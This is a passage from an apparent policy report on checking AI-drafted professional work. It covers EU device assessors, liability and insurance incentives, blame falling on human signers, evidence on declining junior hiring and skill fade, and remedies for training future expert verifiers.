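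A law that Congress passed in December 2020 addresses the pressure more directly by giving the FAA a say in who joins these units and allowing fines for supervisors who interfere with them. If a hospital employs its own accredited reviewers, they would need similar protection. If a reviewer thinks the AI is omitting test results but the manager wants the letters out by Friday, the reviewer should be able to tell the regulator without asking the manager first.

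### Europe's private assessors

In the European Union, private companies do much of the work of approving medical devices. National authorities designate them as notified bodies, and a manufacturer chooses and pays one to examine its product and quality system. The notified body issues a certificate, makes regular surveillance visits, and can suspend the certificate if it finds problems.

A breast implant scandal showed the limits of this arrangement. The French company PIP had a certificate from the notified body TÜV Rheinland but filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone, which it hid before inspections. The inspectors announced their visits and mainly checked the quality system and its documents. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices or arrive unannounced, although they had to act on signs that a device might not meet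 requirements. French courts later held TÜV Rheinland negligent.

The EU responded with stricter rules, which took effect in May 2021. They require unannounced audits and stronger clinical evidence, so each assessment takes longer. Notified bodies also had to apply for designation again, and only about 20 had received it when the rules took effect. In the terms used for checking drafts, the rules raised L and lowered C.

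By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 older certificates were due to expire between the start of 2023 and May 2024, but the notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then. Hospitals could have lost products they had used safely for years, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

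Manufacturers caused some of the delay, since many applied late or sent incomplete files. But an assessor needs years of experience with the kind of device in question, and manufacturers and hospitals recruit the same people. Accreditation gave Europe more organisations that could sign a certificate, about 50 by late 2024, but it did not quickly produce more people who could assess a device such as a heart valve. The extension also kept devices approved under the weaker rules on sale for longer.

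The AI Act will create more work for some of these assessors. Providers of most high-risk systems in Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants, may assess their own compliance, but certain biometric systems need a notified body. If a medical device containing AI already needs a notified body, that body would also check the AI requirements during its usual assessment, so it would need staff who understand both the device and machine learning. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the national authorities responsible for the Act, and the technical standards that specify what assessors should test were late. The postponement to August 2028 for such products gives notified bodies more time to hire, but they will need some of that time to finish assessing the last of the older devices.

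### Why a deployer may check too little

Approval determines who may release work. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, affects how much those people or firms spend on checking it. Catalini and colleagues model a firm that chooses how many AI agents to use and how much to spend on verification. The firm's profit is its revenue minus the costs of verification and computing and the liability it expects to bear. It keeps adding checks until the next one would cost more than it saves in liability. Its best verification budget therefore rises with its liability and the number of agents, and falls as the agents become more reliable.

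A firm counts only the harm it will have to pay for. Suppose an error causes 1,000 of harm on average, and a six-minute check costs 10 and finds 80% of errors. Suppose also that the firm can divide its 10,000 drafts into five equal groups with error rates of 5%, 2.5%, 1.5%, 0.7% and 0.3%. A check in the riskiest group prevents 5% × 80% × 1,000 = 40 of harm on average. A check prevents 12 in the third group but only 5.6 in the fourth, which is less than the check costs.

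| Share of the harm the organisation pays for | Drafts it checks | Expert hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,000 | 600 | 56 |
| 60% | 4,000 | 400 | 80 |
| 40% | 2,000 | 200 | 120 |
| 20% | None | 0 | 200 |

An organisation that pays for 20% of the harm acts rationally if it checks nothing, because even a check in the riskiest group saves it only 8, which is less than the check costs. Patients or clients bear the other 80% of the harm.

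Catalini and colleagues add that checking produces tools, legal precedents and knowledge about how AI fails, which also benefit other firms. The firm that pays for the checking gets only part of the benefit, so it has another reason to check too little. Buyers may also be unable to tell carefully checked work from unchecked work, and then the cheaper product outsells the other. Strict liability, compulsory insurance and mandatory audit trails would make deployers bear more of the harm. In their model, AI companies would then sell a guaranteed result and compete on their ability to pay if it is wrong.

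EU law is moving partly in this direction. A 2024 directive gives member states until 9 December 2026 to treat software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers injury and damage to property, but not purely financial losses such as an unjustified debt claim.

Stronger liability does not create more verifiers, however. In the table, an organisation that pays for all the harm wants 600 hours of checking but has only 400. It can offer higher wages, which takes experts from elsewhere, or hold back some of the riskier drafts. Liability also has no effect on errors that nobody discovers, such as a refused scan that would have shown a tumour, and little effect on a company that would go bankrupt before it paid.

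### Blame without control

The person who signs may also bear the liability that the deployer avoids. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

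In 2018, for example, a test car that Uber had fitted with self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. Crash investigators blamed Vasquez, but they also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and its failure to watch for complacency among its drivers.

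A doctor with 2.4 minutes for each AI-drafted letter would be in a similar position. The doctor signs the letter, although the hospital sets the pace and the developer sets the error rate. This arrangement can also weaken the incentive in Catalini and colleagues' model. If patients sue the doctor personally and the hospital pays only part of the damages, the hospital moves down the table and buys fewer hours of checking.

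Garfield's solicitors face less of this risk for now, because one of them founded the firm and helped design its checks. The risk would be greater for a salaried solicitor who had to answer for 10,000 documents a month and could not stop the system. A fair rule would hold individuals responsible for the errors they could have found in the time they had, and the organisation responsible for how much time it gave them.

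### Who answers in Utah

David Nau, a pharmacy professor, explains in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that a Doctronic physician will remain the named prescriber in Utah's prescription pilot even when the AI decides alone. That physician may never have seen the request.

According to Nau, Doctronic has acknowledged that the company and its physicians are liable for problems its system causes. But Stanford Law School notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. A court might refuse to enforce the disclaimer against an injured patient, but the patient would have to sue to find out. A regulator could avoid this uncertainty by requiring companies to accept liability as a condition of approval and forbidding terms that contradict it.

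Nau also points out that the patient's usual doctor might not know about a renewal without looking for it. If the patient's blood pressure then rises for months, each doctor could reasonably think the other was watching it.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Politico reported at the pilot's launch in January 2026 that Doctronic had bought a malpractice policy that covers the AI system itself. Malpractice insurance normally covers named professionals and their employers, so it is poorly suited to a system that acts alone. A doctor who carelessly signs a wrong AI draft will usually have the same cover as one who wrote the draft, because the policy covers the doctor's negligence whatever tool the doctor used.

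Some insurers are trying to exclude harm caused by AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion that also applies to insurance against professional errors. If such exclusions spread, organisations would have to pay for AI errors themselves, which might make them check more or might leave victims uncompensated.

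English solicitors have more protection. The SRA requires a company such as Garfield to have at least £3 million of cover for each claim, and its minimum terms allow only listed exclusions. An insurer that dislikes a firm's use of AI can charge more or refuse to cover the firm, but it can't add an AI exclusion to the compulsory policy.

Specialist insurers now sell cover for AI failures. Armilla offers it with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company audits AI agents against its own standard before insuring them. Such insurance comes close to the guaranteed results that Catalini and colleagues predict.

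Insurance can reduce the incentive to check AI output if the premium does not depend on how carefully an organisation checks. Ideally, an insurer would charge less to organisations that detect a larger share of errors, but serious AI errors are too recent and too rare for reliable claims statistics. Tests with deliberately seeded errors could partly make up for the missing data, if the insurer chose the errors and the organisation could not tell them from real ones.

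### Whether liability improves checking

The evidence from medicine on whether liability improves care is mixed. In 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice liability and the quality of care, most of which found no link between the two. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that doctors in American military hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatients who could not sue because they were on active duty, with no measurable harm to them. This suggests that some of the extra care for other patients was wasted. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually increased after five states capped damages.

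Malpractice law may be a poor test of the theory. Most injured patients never claim, and insurers rarely adjust premiums to a doctor's own record, so even a careless doctor pays for little of the harm.

Auditing is a closer comparison with sign-off. Since 2009 the partner in charge of a British audit has had to sign the report personally; before that, the firm's name was enough. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li compared audits before and after the change and found that several measures of quality improved. Fees also rose, which may mean that partners insisted on more work before signing. In the United States, audit firms have had to disclose the partner's name since 2017, but the partner does not sign personally. Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found no clear improvement in audit quality from that rule. The British result suggests that a personal signature can lead to better checking when the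 person who signs can demand more hours, but a verifier with a fixed 2.4 minutes per draft could only refuse to sign.

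## Training the next generation of experts

Liability can make organisations want more experts, but only training produces them, and it takes years (nearly six for a UK radiologist).

Trainees spend much of their training on routine work. A trainee radiologist drafts a report, a consultant reads the same scan and corrects the draft, and weeks later a biopsy may show who was right. Junior auditors learn by matching invoices to payments, and junior lawyers by reading contracts. Catalini and colleagues add that juniors who work beside an expert see which details the expert ignores, which is hard to learn from a textbook. AI can now do much of this routine work more cheaply than a junior can.

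### The missing junior loop

Catalini and colleagues call the resulting danger the "missing junior loop". Organisations that give junior work to AI save money now, but fewer people then gain the experience they would need to check AI later. In the model, experience grows with practice and decays without it:

yearly change in experience = routine practice + simulated practice − decay rate × experience.

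If practice stays constant, experience settles at

(routine practice + simulated practice) ÷ decay rate.

Suppose each member of a profession gains 1,000 hours of experience a year from routine practice and loses a tenth of their accumulated experience over the same period. Their experience levels off at 1,000 ÷ 0.1 = 10,000 hours. If AI takes over 60% of the routine work, practice falls to 400 hours a year and experience eventually falls to 4,000 hours. In this model, the cost of a check is inversely proportional to the expert's experience, so each check would cost 2.5 times as much at the same wage.

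The damage builds up slowly. After five years, experience would still be about 7,600 hours, and a check would cost 31% more, rising to 61% more after ten years. An employer therefore sees the savings long before the cost, and some of the cost falls on other employers who would have hired the people it trained.

Simulated practice could fill the gap. Keeping experience at 10,000 hours would take 600 simulated hours per person each year, or 1,200 if a simulated hour taught only half as much as a real one. Catalini and colleagues also suggest adding simulation in proportion to how far experience has fallen below its target. A fixed yearly amount would work better, because the proportional rule reduces the extra practice as experience nears the target and, with these figures, would hold experience at only 7,000 hours.

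The model's decay rate is not based on data, and the model assumes that automation reduces human practice. It also leaves out what people learn by checking, so a junior who reviews AI drafts and finds out which were wrong gains no experience, although in reality this may be good practice.

### Whether employers are hiring fewer juniors

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million US workers. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Most of the change comes from reduced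 hiring, not dismissals.

This is consistent with the missing junior loop, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys.

Higher interest rates are a rival explanation. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and followed US interest rates. Once they accounted for those rates, the launch of ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. Their unemployment figures come from benefit claims, which miss many graduates who have never had a job, so they also examined LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. But the LinkedIn job data end in December 2024, and the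 gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure kept widening into 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used public data and found a relative fall in employment of about 16% for the youngest workers in exposed industries. The same industries saw similar falls after the recessions of 2001 (about 15%) and 2008 (about 18%), which generative AI cannot explain. Older workers in these industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but apparently have not this time. A second public dataset showed a fall of either 12% or 2%, depending on the method. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Danish research in which AI adoption was not the main cause of the decline in early-career jobs.

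Young people are probably finding fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI, but nobody yet knows how much of this is due to AI. The cause affects whether hiring will recover when the economy does. Whatever the cause, a drop in junior hiring in 2026 will leave fewer senior experts in 2034.

These averages also cover many jobs that need no licence. *Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026) reports that a record 84.6% of that year's US law graduates found jobs that require or anticipate admission to the bar. The number of jobs graduates found fell by 7.7%, but the share held up because the class was also 7.0% smaller. Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 7.5% fewer graduates. Gray and Taylor wonder whether AI is partly responsible, but the decline also followed several years of unusually heavy hiring.

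FindLaw cites a survey of 141 American and Canadian firms that hired 3,296 experienced lawyers and 3,039 entry-level lawyers in 2025. Hiring an experienced lawyer immediately gives a firm someone who can check AI output, but it doesn't increase the number of lawyers in the profession.

The four largest accountancy firms in the UK cut their graduate intakes by between 6% (at PwC) and 29% over two years, according to Accountancy Age's *The Big Four's new favourite grad is AI* (2025). They were also cutting costs and moving work abroad. The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought* (2026) reports that PwC chose not to automate or offshore some routine work so that juniors would learn to see the judgement in accounts that "could look black and white to an AI machine". PwC alone pays for that training, but competitors can later hire the people it trained.

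### Whether skills fade after using AI

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. They compared those from the three months before the centres introduced the software with those from the three months after.

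*Augmentation or erosion* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups were equally likely to have adenomas, about one in 17 of the later patients left with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found.

That condition may not hold, because the study was observational and the later patients may have been healthier or had different reasons for the examination. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine.

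A larger trial from Norway did not reproduce the result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
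|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' polyp detection rate hardly changed. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. But their rate without it was about the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the software.

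This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish study. Only six experienced doctors took part, and the confidence interval for their change includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were gaining ordinary practice throughout, which could have hidden some deskilling. The trial had no control group that worked without AI for the whole period, so it can't separate the two effects.

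### Learning with AI from the start

A trainee who uses AI from the first day may never build the skill that the Polish doctors seem to have lost. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who could ask GPT-4 for help did 48% better than the others on math practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

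Working adults show a similar pattern. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a trial in which Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a task with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and they had not finished the task significantly faster. Developers who had let the AI do the work scored lowest.

However, withholding answers does not always help novices. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a semester-long trial with 329 participants, in which novices given only reflection questions often failed to act on them. Beginners still need a person or a tool to tell them what they got wrong.

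The results from medical training are more favourable, perhaps because teachers designed the sessions. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial with 12 residents learning to read breast ultrasound. Those who learned with AI scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, residents did best when they had both AI and a teacher.

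Human teaching may still be better for hands-on skills. *Effectiveness of traditional, artificial intelligence-assisted, and virtual reality training modalities* compared ways of teaching heart ultrasound. People who learned from a teacher scored 15.8 out of 25 and those who learned with AI scored 13.4. The researchers counted AI as non-inferior because they had allowed a difference of five points, a fifth of the scale. Three months later the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

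All these trials measured test scores soon after training or a few months later. None showed that AI brings people to a full qualification sooner. But they show why a supervisor should test trainees without AI before letting them check its work, since a good score with AI may be a poor measure of the trainee's own skill.

### Service work already crowds out teaching

UK radiology trainees have plenty of routine work, but too few consultants have time to correct them. In the Royal College of Radiologists' census, 83% of clinical directors were concerned that staff shortages were harming training, and the College reports that most consultants have less time for teaching and supervision than they should. This shortage of supervision began before AI could take over trainees' routine work, so losing that work is only part of the training problem.

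A department under pressure can easily cut teaching because the loss doesn't show for years. Suppose the organisation with 10,000 drafts a month spends 40 of its 400 monthly expert hours correcting the practice work of two trainees. Its verifiers then check 3,600 drafts a month instead of 4,000, and residual errors rise from 136 to about 142. After five years the trainees qualify and add 200 hours a month. Even with 40 hours still going to teaching, the organisation can then check 5,600 drafts a month, and residual errors fall to about 110.

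Over the five years, teaching would lead to about 380 extra missed errors. Making up for them would take another 15 months, so the training would start to reduce the total number of missed errors only after a little over six years, provided that the trainees stay. A manager with a yearly budget and a queue of unread scans has little reason to offer this training.

### Remedies and how long they take

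| Remedy | Time until it adds a qualified verifier |
|---|---|
| Keep retiring experts for part-time checking | Weeks or months, if their licences are still valid |
| Fund more training posts | 5.8 years for a UK radiologist; about three for a newly qualified UK accountant, and longer before they may sign an audit |
| Protect some lists for reading without AI | Adds none by itself; improves people who still need up to 5.8 years |
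| Use simulated cases with known answers | The same; it might shorten training, but nobody has measured by how much |
| Have trainees review AI errors | The same |

The College wants departments to set aside more lists (batches of scans assigned to one reader) for training, with time in the trainers' schedules to teach from them. Some of these lists could be read without AI, so that trainees have to search the whole image and commit to a conclusion. No trial has tested such lists, and the case for them rests on experiments like Shen and Tamkin's. They would also reduce the time that AI saves. If a breast screening programme saved 44% of readings, as in the Swedish trial, but then had two readers assess a tenth of its mammograms without AI, the saving would fall to about 40%.

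Simulated cases let a trainee see rare problems much more often. Breast screening finds about six cancers per 1,000 women, so a reader would have to read more than 8,000 examinations to see 50 cancers. A teaching set of 100 old mammograms, each with a confirmed diagnosis, can include 50 cancers. Breast screening readers in the UK already take test sets like this under a scheme called PERFORMS.

The number of practice cases seems to matter. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* compares two trials of AI-assisted training for medical students. Students who practised on 100 hip X-rays improved significantly, while those who practised on 15 chest X-rays did no better than a control group. The chest X-ray task was also harder, with several possible findings.

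Trainees who train only on simulated sets in which half the cases show cancer may be unprepared for how rare it is in practice, so some sets should have realistic proportions. Law and auditing have fewer cases with known answers than medicine does. For example, a weak contract clause may never reach a court. Teachers in these fields could plant errors in old files, as organisations do to measure detection rates.

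Every organisation that checks AI output collects real AI errors, which it can readily use as teaching material. In *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource*, ultrasound residents studied cases in which an AI system gave inconsistent answers for different views of the thyroid, in a discussion led by a teacher. Their accuracy improved immediately, but the trial did not establish an advantage four weeks later. One session is probably not enough, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI's mistakes from that of the teacher.

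More training posts would do most to increase the total number of experts. The College commissioned a model in which 10% more posts would close half the shortfall of radiologists and save £100 million after ten years, compared with relying on overtime and outside companies. The model also assumes that each radiologist's productivity rises by 1.9% a year, or 21% over ten years, so the new posts may account for only part of the improvement. Smaller departments would need extra support to take on trainees, and hospitals often learn too late whether they will get the money.

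Bringing back retired experts is the quickest remedy, but a small one. More than a fifth of UK consultant radiologists, equivalent to roughly 1,000 full-time posts, expect to retire by 2030. If half of them came back for one day a week, they would fill the equivalent of about 100 posts, against a shortfall of 2,313. If they spent that whole day reading scans, they would read more than 100 full-time consultants usually do, because other consultants spend only about half their time on it. They could instead teach, freeing working consultants to read scans. Their skills may fade too, so they should take the same seeded-error tests as everyone else.

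### Whether training can be shorter, or smaller

Some employers expect AI to speed up training. ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026) describes a new version of Deloitte's three-year graduate programme, which began in September and is meant to help trainees learn faster. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) argues that a good AI assistant can give a new analyst examples and explanations that once took months to pick up. PwC's chief people officer says a graduate trainee already does what a senior associate did three to five years ago.

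A verifier needs to notice when AI output is wrong, and wrong AI suggestions misled inexperienced mammogram readers more often than very experienced ones. Deloitte could test its new training programme by planting errors in audit files and comparing how many are caught by graduates of the new and old programmes.

A stronger objection is that better AI may make many verifiers unnecessary. If an AI system makes few enough errors, checking a small sample can replace full review. Experts may speed this up themselves, because each correction they make can become training data for the next system. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse".

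Forecasts of this kind are hard to use for planning. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. If the UK had followed that advice, it would have had almost no newly trained consultant radiologists since about 2022, making its present shortage worse. But AI is now improving much faster. Frank and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that pace, it would double more than twenty times before a radiologist who starts training today qualifies.

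Nobody can say what a radiologist who starts training now will have to check, but training too many would do less harm than training too few. Surplus radiologists can still perform biopsies, advise other doctors and see patients, whereas a shortage takes about six years to correct. That favours funding the training posts now. The argument is weaker for jobs that consist almost entirely of drafting and checking documents, because surplus experts would have less other work to do.
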